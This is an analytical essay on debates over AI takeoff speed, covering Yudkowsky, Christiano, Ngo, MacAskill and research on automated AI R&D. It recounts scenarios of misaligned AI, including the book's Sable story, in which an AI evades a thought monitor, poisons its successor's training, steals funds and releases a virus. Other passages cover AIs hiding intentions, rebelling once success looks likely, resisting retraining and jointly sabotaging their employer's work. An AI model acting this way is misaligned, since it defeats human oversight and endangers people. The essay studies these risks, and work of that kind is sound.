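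The main objection is that developers have much more control over an AI than evolution had over people. They train it by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the connections in a neural network so that its outputs score better. Natural selection can influence a brain only through genes, which carry little information compared with what a person learns in a lifetime. It couldn't correct people's desires when they started using contraception. Developers can examine an AI's behaviour, adjust the whole network and examine it again. If this training is what makes the AI more capable, they can also keep training it to behave well at each stage.

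Yudkowsky expects this objection and replies that human evolution is the only known case in which an outer process of selection or training produced general intelligence. He thinks critics give too much weight to examples in which this did not happen. The limit on how much information genes can pass on may also matter less than it seems. Much of the human genome appears to do nothing, so evolution might have used that space if passing on more information would have helped.

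Yudkowsky's reply is a good reason not to ignore the human case, but one case can't show which of its features caused the result. Humans made their sharp gain through learning and culture, which changed much faster than genes could. For AI to follow the same pattern, most of its gain would have to happen outside the training that shapes its goals, or that training would have to improve its abilities much more reliably than its goals. Yudkowsky argues for the second in points 21 and 22. He says training corrects an AI's false beliefs because they lead to wrong predictions, but an AI with the wrong goal can still behave well on every example its developers test. He also thinks that a fairly simple set of mental skills works across many subjects, while no equally simple principle makes an AI's goals turn out well.

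Later in June 2022, Nate Soares, then executive director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), named this event the "sharp left turn" in an essay. In his scenario, an AI begins to apply its abilities far beyond what it was trained on and becomes skilled at subjects such as physics, biological engineering and psychology, but the training that made it behave well does not carry over to these subjects. The AI does not need to rewrite its code for this to happen. Like Yudkowsky, Soares used human evolution as an example.

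Soares combined the claim that an AI's abilities would generalise better than its alignment with the claim that this would happen suddenly. The first could be true without the second. A gap between abilities and alignment that developed over twenty years could still be fatal, especially if the AI hid it. But a slower change would give developers more chances to notice the problem and try something else, so a sharp turn increases the risk but is not necessary for it.

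### The 2021 arguments with Christiano and Ngo

Yudkowsky had defended most of these ideas the year before. In September 2021, he wrote comments on Christiano's "Takeoff Speeds", and the two then argued in an online chat. Christiano predicted an economic boom, but Yudkowsky expected world output to keep growing at about 5 percent a year until everyone died within seconds. By Christiano's economic definition, this would be an extremely fast takeoff, even if AI had been improving for decades.

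Yudkowsky thought better AI might do little for production, partly because of regulation. He said people could already design a vaccine in a day but needed years to get permission to sell it. He also thought the company that ended the world might have the technology for a true self-driving car, which regulators would have approved a few years later. Christiano answered that AI could improve factories, solar panels, robots and much else, and that at least one country would probably allow this. Their disagreement about economic growth was therefore partly about governments, and settling it would not show how smoothly AI itself improves.

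The rest of the discussion was about whether small technical improvements have small effects. Yudkowsky argued that an AI that can hide 95 percent of what it is doing from its programmers has a reason to do nothing suspicious, whereas an AI that can hide everything has a reason to act. He also said he knew of no company that had 95 percent of Amazon's ideas a little before Amazon did and reached a tenth of its value. The first example is stronger, because Amazon's value depends on beating its competitors as well as on how well its technology works.

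Christiano had argued that an AI mediocre at improving itself would come before one that was great at it. Yudkowsky replied with the example of a nuclear chain reaction, where a tiny difference in the cause makes an enormous difference in the result. If each fission causes an average of 0.999 further fissions, a million fissions dwindle to about 45 after 10,000 generations. If each causes 1.001, they grow to about 22 billion.

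Growth can still be slow when the multiplication factor is above one. At 1.001, the reaction takes 693 generations to double. That is quick when a generation lasts a fraction of a second, but if each new generation of AI took a month to build, doubling would take 58 years. Yudkowsky's analogy supports a fast takeoff only if generations are short or the multiplication factor is well above one.

Christiano expected AI to contribute as much to progress as human researchers when it did research about as fast as they did, so its capability would be doubling in roughly a year at that point. He asked why AI should overtake people only when it could double its capability in ten seconds. After the first one-year doubling, the next might take 6 months, then 3. If each doubling kept taking half as long as the last, the total time would never exceed two years, however many there were. Christiano's gradual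 takeoff could therefore still end very abruptly. He also thought a hard takeoff was very likely if people refused to use AI for AI research and then suddenly changed their minds, which is a form of the overhang that made Carlsmith worry about pauses.

Yudkowsky insisted that self-improvement was not the "lynchpin" of his view. He described an AI that designs a better version of itself, escapes and continues its research on stolen computers, but he offered this as one possible route. He also imagined a persuasive AI that talks voters in several countries into opening their borders and building more houses. In that scenario, world output doubles over four years, as Christiano's definition of a slow takeoff requires, and developers build dangerous AGI only afterwards. Yudkowsky thought everyone would still die. He expected the same outcome if dozens of companies reached AGI together through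 many small innovations.

These answers show most clearly that Yudkowsky predicted a fast, discontinuous or concentrated takeoff, but that his argument did not require one. They also made the argument hard to test. Christiano wanted to bet on events before the end of the world and complained that Yudkowsky's view rarely ruled anything out. Yudkowsky named some possibilities that would support Christiano's view, such as trillions of dollars of investment in AI, but they couldn't find many events that would support Yudkowsky's in time to matter. As a result, Yudkowsky could claim little credit for earlier surprises that he had not predicted, though his view could still be true.

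Ngo also had doubts about self-improvement. He opened his second conversation with Yudkowsky by saying that Yudkowsky's early writings on it had relied too much on a powerful abstraction. In a document from the same month, Ngo offered another explanation of the gap between humans and chimpanzees. The two species have very similar brains and diverged fairly recently, so he doubted that humans had acquired a fundamentally new way of thinking. He thought chimpanzees lacked an accumulated culture that would direct their intelligence towards useful skills. Developers train AIs on human culture from the beginning, so a later AI would not get a sudden gain from discovering it.

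This is a stronger reply to Yudkowsky than saying that AI is different from evolution, because it explains why the gain happened once and might not happen again. But culture may not be the only source of such gains. In a comment on the document, the researcher Carl Shulman suggested that an AI could become much more useful by making fewer mistakes in long chains of reasoning. If each step is 99 percent likely to be right, a chain of 100 steps succeeds 37 percent of the time. At 99.9 percent, it succeeds 90 percent of the time. A modest improvement in reliability could therefore greatly increase what the AI can do, with no change in its basic design.

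Ngo also thought there was a continuum between memorising patterns and general intelligence. He expected AIs that were still far from fully general to become superhuman at programming, proving theorems and many kinds of scientific research. Yudkowsky could imagine an AI proving the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved problem in mathematics, before the end of the world, but he did not think one would design nanomachinery before then. He doubted that systems like GPT-3 would develop the depth of human thought just by learning more patterns.

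In a later conversation with Ngo, Yudkowsky conceded that GPT-3 was some evidence for the view of Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. He considered that view close to Christiano's. He declined to say which abilities current systems lacked, because a correct list could help someone build AGI. That may be responsible, but it leaves readers unable to judge a central part of his case for a sudden gain.

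Takeoff speed also affected what Ngo and Yudkowsky expected governments to do. Ngo hoped for an effort at least comparable to the response to COVID-19, and expected the case for action to grow stronger as people saw more examples of misalignment. He thought Yudkowsky expected much less, partly because he expected a faster takeoff and partly because he had a lower opinion of governments.

### MIRI's revised version

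MIRI later published a revised version of the list, last updated in May 2025. It has a new introduction and a shorter final section, and it mostly replaces "pivotal act" with "pivotal use". The introduction draws on a short argument from Yudkowsky's (2016) reply to the economist Bryan Caplan, with one significant change.

In 2016, Yudkowsky based the case for taking misaligned AI seriously on Bostrom's orthogonality and instrumental convergence theses and a third premise, "rapid capability gain and large capability differences". By this he meant that AIs might become more capable very quickly, end up with a very large advantage, or both. An AI that gained a large advantage slowly would therefore also have satisfied the third premise. He added that people might be able to prevent such gains through deliberate effort.

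MIRI's new introduction also has three parts, but it replaces rapid capability gain with the difficulty of alignment. It starts from the claim that people will probably soon build AIs far smarter than themselves. It still assumes a large difference in capability, but it does not claim that AI must gain its advantage quickly, so a reader could accept the whole basic case and expect a takeoff of thirty years.

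MIRI gave no reason for the change, and it may reflect what the editors thought new readers needed to hear first. Yudkowsky had not withdrawn his prediction of a sudden gain, since point 15 and its evolutionary analogy remain unchanged in the revised list.

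## The intelligence explosion in the 2025 book

In 2025, Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* for people who had never followed the earlier debates. They claim that if anyone builds an artificial superintelligence with current or foreseeable methods, everyone will almost certainly die.

The first part of the book gives the general case. The second part, chapters 7 to 9, tells a story in which an AI named Sable takes over the world. The third argues for an international ban on further progress towards superintelligence. An official online supplement answers common questions and contains the authors' clearest remarks about takeoff.

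### What the authors claim about speed

The book has little about an intelligence explosion. In *More Was Possible* (2025), a review for the magazine *Asterisk*, Clara Collier found only two sentences on fast takeoff in the introduction, with no argument that one is likely. The book does discuss the point at which AIs can build smarter AIs, which then build still smarter ones. According to a colleague at MIRI, the authors kept such passages short because this feedback loop was plausible but far from certain and didn't change the main argument.

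Yudkowsky and Soares are more direct in the supplement. On the page *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, they answer the title's question with "Probably." They think it "decently likely" that an AI will learn to improve itself recursively and become superintelligent with unprecedented speed. But they say their argument requires only that AIs keep getting better at predicting and steering the world until they surpass people, whether that happens quickly or slowly.

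Yudkowsky and Soares again expect a threshold mainly because of the comparison with chimpanzees. The human brain grew gradually to three or four times the size of a chimpanzee's, and they note that AI can grow by such a factor quickly. The language model GPT-2 had about 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. An unofficial estimate for GPT-4, released four years later, is 1.8 trillion.

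These figures also show how little the comparison can predict. A thousandfold increase is about five quadruplings, and none of them made AI superhuman at everything. Yudkowsky and Soares admit they don't know where any threshold lies. Another quadrupling might be enough, or AI might need a new design and a decade of research. They also suggest that AI might lack just one ability, such as long-term memory, and improve sharply once somebody adds it.

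Yudkowsky and Soares draw advice about timing from this. Hominids took millions of years to get "halfway to the moon", as they put it, and then two days to finish the journey. If AI might progress like that, governments can't safely wait until it is slightly better than people at every mental task. By their account, the chance of a fast takeoff is a reason to act soon, but their prediction that everyone dies does not depend on it.

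### Where the main argument could need an explosion

In *Contra Collier on IABIED* (2025), Max Harms checked this by going through another reviewer's summary of the argument one claim at a time. The argument is that machines can surpass people at everything, as they already have at chess. Developers train an AI rather than design it, so they don't understand its mind and can't specify what it will value. It will therefore end up with goals they didn't intend. Almost any goal gives it reasons to seek power and to remove the humans who might switch it off. People will get only one chance to make a superintelligence safe.

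Harms, who works at MIRI, thought that only the claim about having one chance could plausibly depend on an explosion, and he seems right that the others don't. For example, to show how goals go wrong, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a chatbot called Mink, which its makers train to keep users chatting. Scott Alexander's *Book Review* (2025) describes several possible results. Mink might come to prefer artificial partners to human ones, or strings of nonsense that trigger its liking for conversation more strongly than any conversation does. The example doesn't depend on whether Mink takes one year or forty to become superintelligent.

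This is a change from Yudkowsky's early work. As Collier points out, in 2006 he assumed that programmers would write an AI by hand, and he expected its values to shift suddenly and drastically as it improved itself. The explosion was part of his explanation for why the AI would be misaligned, whereas the 2025 book explains misalignment by training. Collier objects that the authors have reached the same conclusion from opposite assumptions about how people build AI, which makes her doubt that evidence could change their minds. Her complaint about them is fair, but the newer explanation has to be judged on its merits, and it works without an explosion.

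The argument also does not require a concentrated takeoff. In a passage that Harms quotes, Yudkowsky and Soares say they could have told a story about thousands of superhuman AIs, all waiting for a day when rebellion would succeed. In the supplement, they say that whether one AI will come to dominate is a hard question.

### How quickly Sable becomes dangerous

The book's story is about one AI, Sable, which a company called Galvanic builds with three technical advances. Sable has a long-term memory, reasons in long lists of numbers instead of English, and gets much smarter when it runs on more chips at once, which the book calls parallel scaling. Galvanic tests parallel scaling by having Sable work on hard mathematical problems for 16 hours overnight on all the company's chips.

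Galvanic has trained Sable not to think about improving itself or escaping, and a smaller AI monitors its thoughts. But in Alexander's summary, the thoughts that survive this supervision are the ones that come closest to the forbidden subjects without setting off an alarm. Eventually Sable thinks in different terms. The book compares this to an alarm that detects thoughts about gods throwing lightning bolts but misses thoughts about electricity and air pressure. In these new terms, Sable decides that it wants to escape. It arranges its answers so that when Galvanic trains on them, the weaker version Galvanic sells to the public acquires the same wish.

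Copies of that version find one another online, steal cryptocurrency and rent computers on which to run the full Sable. Over the following months, Sable gathers money and human helpers and sabotages rival AI companies. It then releases a virus that seems like a mild cold but gives each victim an average of twelve kinds of cancer. People hand over enormous computing power in the hope of a cure and let AI run much of the economy to replace lost workers. Sable makes itself superintelligent only after this. It had held back because it wasn't sure a smarter successor would share its goals.

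The explosion therefore comes at the end, after people have lost control. Harms says the authors chose an AI that couldn't improve itself much, to show that their case doesn't depend on self-improvement. The story succeeds in showing this, since Sable becomes dangerous mainly because its makers give it better methods and more chips.

The Sable story does much less to show that a gradual takeoff would be just as deadly, because Sable still changes from safe to dangerous overnight. Alexander calls parallel scaling a "deus ex machina". It moves the story from a world where many competing AIs improve over years to one where a single AI becomes dangerous at a particular moment, which is what more moderate people doubt will happen. He says Yudkowsky and Soares should have spent more time defending such an advance if they think it is likely, and he can't see why they included it if they don't.

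Alexander had worked on *AI 2027*, a forecast written as a story, in which an AI gradually becomes misaligned during testing and people gradually hand it control because it is useful. He found that scenario more believable. He suspected that Yudkowsky and Soares thought it too moderate because it gives developers some time to catch dangerous AIs, though he also thought they expected developers to waste that time.

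Readers disagreed about how unusual Sable's overnight change was. In the comments on Harms's essay, Collier described an AI that wakes up with a completely new ability and desire to escape. One commenter replied that the book mentions models from 2024 that had thought about how to avoid retraining, so Sable differs in being clever enough to succeed. He also thought three big advances in one generation was normal, and gave OpenAI's step from GPT-4.5 to its reasoning model o1 as an example. A MIRI colleague of the authors added that the book based its 16-hour run on how o3, a later OpenAI model, had behaved on a set of puzzles.

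The commenter also corrected Collier's claim that Sable invents its non-English way of reasoning during the night, since Galvanic's engineers built it in. But another reader pointed out that Sable does develop a new way of thinking within that system, which makes it more capable and defeats the monitoring. Collier's broader point still holds, because the story depends on safeguards failing at about the moment when the AI becomes able to exploit the failure.

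AI in Context turned the Sable scenario into a 40-minute video. *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* explains that the video changed some of Sable's abilities, including its private way of reasoning, partly because the best models of the time didn't have them. AI in Context considered it plausible that models would have them within a few years.

### Whether having one shot assumes a jump

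Collier's central criticism applies to the general argument as well as the story. In chapters 10 and 11, Yudkowsky and Soares say that humanity gets "one shot" at aligning a superintelligence, which restates Yudkowsky's idea of a first critical try. Collier thinks this assumes without argument that existing AIs are too different from a superintelligence for people to learn anything about it from them. If AI improves continuously, even fairly fast, she says, "we'll have more than one shot at the goal." She reports that Yudkowsky, responding to an earlier version of her review, denied that his arguments depend on fast takeoff, but she disagreed.

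In her reply to Harms, she conceded that it was "not accurate" to say the book depended on an intelligence explosion, as she had first written. She maintained that it depends on some radical discontinuity between the first dangerous AI and earlier ones. She also explained that she was criticizing the book's certainty. She would agree that building superintelligence carries an unacceptably high chance of killing everyone, and she thought the argument might be plausible without such a discontinuity. But she couldn't see how it could then show that every current plan is bound to fail.

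A review in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, makes a similar complaint. It lists what will happen before the first superhuman AI as one of three open questions on which the book's thesis depends. The other two are how hard alignment is and whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity.

Harms replied that having one shot is different from having no relevant experience. If astronomers found an asteroid heading for Earth and there was time for only one attempt to deflect it, engineers' extensive knowledge of spacecraft would help, but a failure would still kill everyone. In his view, present work on alignment is relevant but insufficient. People may learn from many failures with weaker AIs, but none of those failures is practice with an AI that can take over the world.

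The distinction is sound, but it doesn't determine how large the risk is. If enough earlier experience carries over, a single attempt can be quite safe. NASA's first attempt to change an asteroid's orbit, in 2022, succeeded. *A non-review of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* makes a related objection, that Yudkowsky and Soares describe accidents in reactors and spacecraft but never mention the reactors that worked and the spacecraft that came home. Asteroids are an easier problem in one respect, though, because an asteroid can't notice that it is being tested and behave differently, as an AI might.

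Yudkowsky and Soares develop this point on the supplement page *A Closer Look at Before and After*. Before is the period when no AI could kill everyone or successfully resist correction, and After is the period when one AI or a group of them could. Developers have to align an AI Before, and the alignment must still hold After, in conditions where they could never thoroughly test it. A critic of this argument agreed that the two periods differ but thought they might be alike in the ways that matter, just as a machine built in America usually works in Australia.

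### A smooth path across the threshold

An invented case with no jump in it can test whether AI is more like the machine or more like a patient conspirator. Suppose a developer releases a new model every month, and each model's chance of taking over the world is two percentage points higher than the last one's. Every model values a successful takeover at 100, a failed one at 0 and continued cooperation at 60. Under the rule in Carlsmith's framework, a model will rebel when its chance of success exceeds 60 percent. The model with a 58 percent chance therefore does everything the developer asks, but the model released two months later, with a 62 percent chance, rebels.

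The two models are almost equally capable and have the same goals. The first model's good behaviour gave no evidence of whether it was loyal, because a loyal model would have behaved the same way. To this extent Yudkowsky and Soares are right. Smooth progress makes successive AIs similar, but a small change in their prospects can still reverse their behaviour.

Other evidence from the first model would still apply to the second. If the developers could read the first model's reasoning and found it calculating its chances, they would have good reason to distrust the second. They could also trick a model into believing it was strong enough to win, and a model that is only slightly more capable should be only slightly better at detecting the trick. Some models might also rebel earlier. One that valued cooperation at only 10 would rebel as soon as its chance of winning reached 12 percent. It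 would fail 88 times out of 100, giving people an unmistakable warning, and the other 12 times it would win and leave no survivors.

So the dispute is about which evidence gathered below the threshold still holds above it. Collier is wrong that continuous progress guarantees more than one chance, since a single successful takeover would rule out further attempts. But Yudkowsky and Soares need to show not only that the threshold exists, but also that every kind of evidence available just below it will mislead people above it, or that people won't use that evidence.

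Takeoff speed limits how much of this evidence people can gather. In the example, the chance of success takes 25 months to rise from 10 to 60 percent. If a useful experiment takes three months, developers can do eight of them and learn from each before starting the next. If the same rise takes two weeks, they can't finish one. The argument is therefore stronger with a fast takeoff, but it doesn't need a discontinuous one, because the curve can be smooth in both cases.

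People might also be able to move the threshold. Collier objects to the idea that any AI above a certain level of intelligence could take over the world, since that also depends on how people and other AIs respond. She expects a wide range in which AIs are better than human experts but still can't take over alone. Biologists told her that the kind of engineering in the Sable story would need many rounds of slow experiments. In the example, better defences might hold the chance of success at 20 percent for years while models improved. A slow takeoff would leave more time to build those defences, if the attackers' AIs didn't improve faster than the defenders'.

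Experience so far gives some support to both sides. The commenter on Harms's essay quotes the book as saying that AI companies trained their chatbots in late 2022, in English, to refuse requests for methamphetamine recipes, and that in 2024 users could still get around this training more easily by asking in Portuguese. That safeguard failed after a fairly small change in conditions. However, Collier notes that later chatbots, with hundreds of millions of users, almost never showed the hostility of Sydney, the persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot that tried to break up a journalist's marriage. Companies could repair these faults because people survived them, and nobody has yet seen whether a repair holds in an AI that could defeat humanity. *A non-review* denies that experience with AI suggests a single point beyond which it's "game over". But all of that experience comes from before any such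 point, so it can show little more than that repairs often carry over from one weak model to the next.

### Why the authors expect warnings to fail

Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that people would respond in time even if AIs misbehaved below the threshold. On the supplement's page *Will there be warning shots?*, they suggest that AIs may never do anything unambiguously alarming while they are still too weak to be dangerous, since an AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence won't destroy a tenth of the planet. They also expect people to get used to bad signs, which they call the Lemoine effect. When an AI tries a little harder to escape than the last one did, they expect that it won't be news, and that by the time an attempt succeeds, it will be too late to respond.

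This second reason makes gradual progress look almost worse than a sudden change, because no single step is shocking enough to provoke a response. But the reason only holds if the steps are small. A failed rebellion like the one in the example would be a large event, and people might react to it as strongly as they did to nuclear accidents, a reaction Carlsmith gave as a counterexample to his own pessimism.

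*Won't there be early warnings researchers can use to identify problems?* argues that even a clear warning helps only if people know what to do about it. Its example is OceanGate, a company that took paying customers to the wreck of the *Titanic* in a small submersible, which imploded in 2023 and killed all five people aboard. Outside engineers had criticised the company's methods five years earlier, so the case is better evidence that people ignore warnings than that they can't interpret them. Developers who catch an AI scheming may face the harder problem, because they can train it until the signs disappear without knowing whether it has stopped scheming.

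### MacAskill and the period in between

MacAskill also thought that the book skipped the most important part of the story, the period between AI of roughly human ability and strong superintelligence. He objected to asking whether humans could align a superintelligence, because they would have AIs to help them. In his picture, people first align or control an AI slightly less capable than AGI. They then work with that AI to align AGI, and with both AIs to align the next one. During this period, people could put vast numbers of AIs to work on alignment and would get a much better idea of what the first superintelligences will be like. He took Yudkowsky to think that a gradual increase in capability is worth little because the first failure will be fatal anyway, and for these reasons he called that view misguided.

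A MIRI colleague of the authors published a reply arguing that a gradual takeoff was safer only in the way that driving off a 200-foot cliff is safer than driving off a 2,000-foot one. He imagined a ruler who feels safe from a coup because he gives his general only one new soldier a day. The army grows as smoothly as possible, but the general's loyalty while a coup would fail is little evidence that he will stay loyal once it would succeed.

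The general is a good argument against the view that slow growth is safe in itself. But a ruler with several years could investigate the general or raise a second army under someone else, and MacAskill proposes using the time in roughly this way. The reply's stronger arguments are that help from AI with alignment won't be available and that companies won't use the time well. An AI too limited to notice that its goals differ from people's is probably also too limited to solve alignment, and one capable of solving it may not want to. Companies have also broken safety promises when these became inconvenient, and competition gives even the careful ones a reason to cut corners.

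Both arguments are reasons for pessimism, but neither shows that the help would be worthless. An AI might be useful for checking proofs or running experiments long before it could solve the whole alignment problem. A misaligned AI might also do honest work on tasks that people can check. How much progress this would allow is unknown and depends partly on whether the period lasts ten years or a month.

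The reply also argued that nobody should stake everyone's lives on gradual progress. Christiano himself had never ruled out a hard takeoff. In 2022 he said he might raise its probability to 50 percent if he lost a bet with Yudkowsky about how soon AI would master difficult mathematics, and he did lose it. This is a good argument for caution, but it doesn't support the claim that a gradual takeoff would be nearly as deadly. If that were true, the chance of a hard one would hardly matter.

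MacAskill answered that he considered the risk of AI takeover enormously important and put it at 1 to 10 percent. He accepted the distinction between insufficient and irrelevant alignment work. But he asked how anyone could be so confident that present work would be insufficient even with help from nearly human-level AIs and any extra time people could gain, and that therefore only a global ban would make a meaningful difference.

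His own optimism depended partly on his forecast of takeoff speed. He expected AI research to accelerate massively once AIs did it, and he regarded this as the key challenge. His best guess was that full automation would produce three to five years of progress, at the current rate, in one year. He put the probability of a much larger explosion at 10 to 20 percent. He thought this relatively modest forecast might explain much of why he was less worried than others who shared his general approach.

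## Automated AI research as the new form of the intelligence explosion

MacAskill expected three to five years' worth of AI progress in a single year. He imagined a company using a very large number of AIs as researchers to design better AIs, which would then take over the research, rather than a machine rewriting its own code. This resembles Hanson's imaginary company UberTool. Hanson doubted that any real company could get far ahead of its rivals in this way, but many researchers now think an AI company might.

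*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that AI agents, humans, automated tests and computers can all take part in this feedback loop. In a note for METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates advanced AI, Tom Cunningham and Parker Whitfill observed that people use "recursive self-improvement" in confusingly different senses. Some mean any feedback from AI into AI research, while others mean only feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, or a process that runs without humans. Most recent forecasts that use the phrase describe an intelligence explosion with many participants.

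### From one AI to an automated laboratory

Tom Davidson, then at Open Philanthropy, set out the case in a talk at Anthropic in September 2023. He used "AGI" to mean an AI that could do all the cognitive work of the researchers at a company like Anthropic. Training it would take a huge number of chips, which the company could then use to run copies of it. In his illustrative calculation, the copies make 40 million forward passes (runs of the neural network from input to output) per second. Even if the AI needed a thousand passes to match one second of human work, the copies would do the work of 40,000 people who never slept. At the time, AI laboratories had only hundreds of people advancing their best systems.

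Davidson thought nobody knew how much faster research would then go. Economists often told him that something other than thinking, such as computing power for experiments, would become the bottleneck. On an extreme version of this view, progress could never go more than two or three times faster. He considered a tenfold acceleration of software progress a real possibility. Software progress includes every improvement that doesn't come from more computing power, such as better algorithms, better data and better ways to use a trained model. Training algorithms had been getting about 2.5 times more efficient each year, so ten years of gains in one year would make them about 10,000 times more efficient. He compared this to going from GPT-2 almost to GPT-4 in a year, except that it would start from an AI as good as the best human researchers.

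An intelligence explosion can happen even though ideas get harder to find. In Davidson's example, one AGI writes three research papers in three months that double its efficiency, so the same chips can now run two AGIs. If the next doubling takes four papers, the two AGIs finish in two months, and progress speeds up even though each paper achieves less. If it takes eight papers, they need four months, and progress slows down. An explosion therefore requires each doubling to take less than twice as much research as the last. Davidson reported that each doubling took slightly less than twice as much for image-recognition algorithms between 2012 and 2016, but he warned that the data were very noisy and might not apply to AGI.

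The example also answers part of Grace's objection to Bostrom. A faster search engine saves Google very little labour, but a company whose product does all its research increases its research capacity every time it improves the product.

Davidson later moved to Forethought, a research group that published two papers on the question in 2025. In the first, he and Daniel Eth argued that automating AI research could cause a "software intelligence explosion", driven by better algorithms and data without new chips. In the second, he and Tom Houlden estimated a probability of about 60 percent that it would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about 20 percent that it would compress more than ten. They focused on software because a company can use a better algorithm almost immediately, while new chips usually take years of manufacturing and construction.

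*AI 2027* (2025) forecast dates for this kind of intelligence explosion. Its takeoff model has several stages between an AI that programs better than the best engineers and a superintelligence. For each stage, the forecasters estimated how long human researchers would need on their own, then adjusted for how much AI was speeding up the work. A stage that needed four years of human research would take less than five months if AI made research ten times faster. In the scenario, a company is running 300,000 copies of one AI by September 2027, each thinking about 50 times as fast as a person. Algorithmic progress is only about 50 times faster than with humans alone, because the copies have to wait for computing power to run experiments. The AI is misaligned and plans to make its successor loyal to it instead of to the company.

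MacAskill relied less on feedback in his paper with Fin Moorhouse, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). They argued that AI able to do the work of human researchers could produce a century of technological progress in a decade, even without a software feedback loop or growth in computing power. The claim is about science and technology in general, so it could be true even if AI itself improved only gradually. They also suggested starting the explosion sooner. If researchers found the easy software improvements now, AIs would have fewer left to find later, and the peak rate of change would be lower. One reader called this reckless because nobody knows where the threshold for an explosion lies.

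### The returns parameter

Researchers summarise Davidson's example with the returns parameter *r*, the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research input doubles. Bostrom's growth equation depended on a similar relation, but he had no way to measure it.

Suppose *r* is 1.2. Each doubling of efficiency then takes 1.78 times as much research as the one before. But once AIs do all the research, each doubling also doubles the number of AI researchers that the same chips can run, so the next doubling takes only 0.89 times as long as the last. If *r* is 0.7, each doubling takes 2.69 times as much research as the one before, and the doubled workforce needs 1.35 times as long. In general, each doubling takes 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long as the previous one, assuming that twice as many researchers get twice as much done.

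The table below assumes that the first doubling takes six months. Ten doublings make software about a thousand times more efficient.

| *r* | Each doubling, compared with the last | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.35 times as long | 7.2 years | 27 years |
| 1.0 | the same | 6 months | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 0.89 times as long | 2.1 months | 3.1 years |
| 1.9 | 0.72 times as long | 0.3 months | 1.7 years |

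If *r* is 1.2, an endless series of doublings would take about 9.2 times as long as the first doubling, or 55 months in total, though physical limits would stop any real technology long before it completed the series. But an *r* above 1 does not guarantee a takeoff of days or weeks. At 1.2, a thousandfold gain takes about three years, which Bostrom would have called a moderate takeoff.

The main estimates of *r* come from Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who based them on the history of three areas of AI research. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) relies on these estimates. Its 22 authors include the deep-learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic, and Davidson. The central estimates lie between 1.2 and 1.9, but the 90 percent credible intervals are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38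 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21, and only the last lies entirely above 1.

The central estimates may also be wrong. Computing power grew quickly during the period they cover, so some of the gains counted as software progress may have depended on bigger computers, which would make *r* too high. But most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, which would make *r* too low. They also measure how efficiently developers can train an AI, although the number of AIs a company can use as researchers depends more directly on how efficiently it can run them.

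Chan and colleagues calculated from the average of the central estimates that full automation would make progress ten times as fast within about 17 months, if no other bottleneck appeared. The average implies that ten times as many researchers would make progress about 25 times as fast, which looks doubtful because Chan and colleagues themselves warn that extra researchers duplicate one another's work. If ten times as many researchers made progress only ten times as fast, and *r* stayed the same, the tenfold acceleration would still take only about 23 months.

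### What could hold it back

Davidson thought the need for computing power to run experiments was the strongest objection, since millions of AI researchers can't speed up an experiment that takes weeks. He suggested they could learn more from each experiment by catching mistakes beforehand, stopping it as soon as the answer was clear and analysing the results more carefully. How much this would help depends on whether researchers can use small experiments to predict what will work in the largest models. Chan and colleagues say the limited evidence suggests that software alone couldn't cause an explosion if experiments had to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Whether experiments have to grow this way is still unsettled.

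A related problem is that some algorithms only help developers who have enough chips. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) describe an extreme case in which better algorithms improve AI only up to a level set by the available computing power. Large numbers of automated researchers could then discover much better algorithms that their company lacked the computing power to use.

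Tasks that resist automation could have a similar effect. Suppose training an AI involves two processes that each use half the computing power, and AI researchers can improve only one of them. Even if they reduced that one's computing use to zero, training would become only twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues expect problems like this to produce "growth spurts", in which progress accelerates and then stalls. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI that improves algorithms to a robot picking apples, in response to claims that current AIs gather only the low-hanging fruit. A growth spurt could still be dangerous. Davidson noted that even if progress eventually stalled, it could first be ten times faster for a while.

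Each cycle also takes time. The largest training runs can last three months or more, although developers can improve a model in other ways without retraining it from scratch. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, argued that growth can't head for infinity at a fixed date, as it does in the simple model when *r* is above 1, unless the time per cycle rapidly approaches zero. But growth can be faster than exponential even if cycles don't get shorter. If each cycle took three months and successive cycles multiplied efficiency by 2, 4, 8 and 16, software would become 1,024 times more efficient in a year.

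The law professor Peter Salib raised another kind of doubt in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024). He argued that AIs have the same reasons to fear a more capable AI as people do. Suppose an AI that makes paperclips builds a cleverer copy with the same goal. If each gets credit only for the paperclips it makes itself, the original has created a stronger competitor for steel. The original would therefore want to solve alignment before building the copy.

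Salib thought the outcome depends on the order in which AIs acquire three abilities: improving themselves, recognising that an improved AI could be dangerous to them, and aligning it. He expected AIs to recognise the danger well before they could align an improved AI, because humans can already see the danger but can't yet solve alignment. He therefore predicted that progress would pause once AI reached roughly human level, "at least if AIs have their way."

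This is a good reason to doubt that an AI acting on its own would rush to improve itself, and Sable holds back for much the same reason in Yudkowsky and Soares's story. It applies less well to a laboratory where managers decide what the AIs work on. The AIs there would have to refuse or sabotage the work, and Salib thought they might coordinate this more easily than humans could. But AIs that can jointly stop their employer's most important project are already largely out of its control. The pause Salib describes would slow the explosion, but it would also confirm that the AIs were misaligned. A participant in the discussion *on the adolescence of technology* also suggested that AIs might pause full self-improvement and still overtake people in other strategically important abilities. Salib himself said that catastrophe doesn't require self-improvement.

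### Whether the current feedback is strong enough

Chan and colleagues calculated what might happen after AIs take over all the research. Cunningham and colleagues asked whether the partial feedback that already exists could keep accelerating progress without more staff or computing power. More research effort improves algorithms, better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI adds to the research effort. The acceleration sustains itself if a 1 percent gain leads, after one pass through this cycle, to another gain of more than 1 percent.

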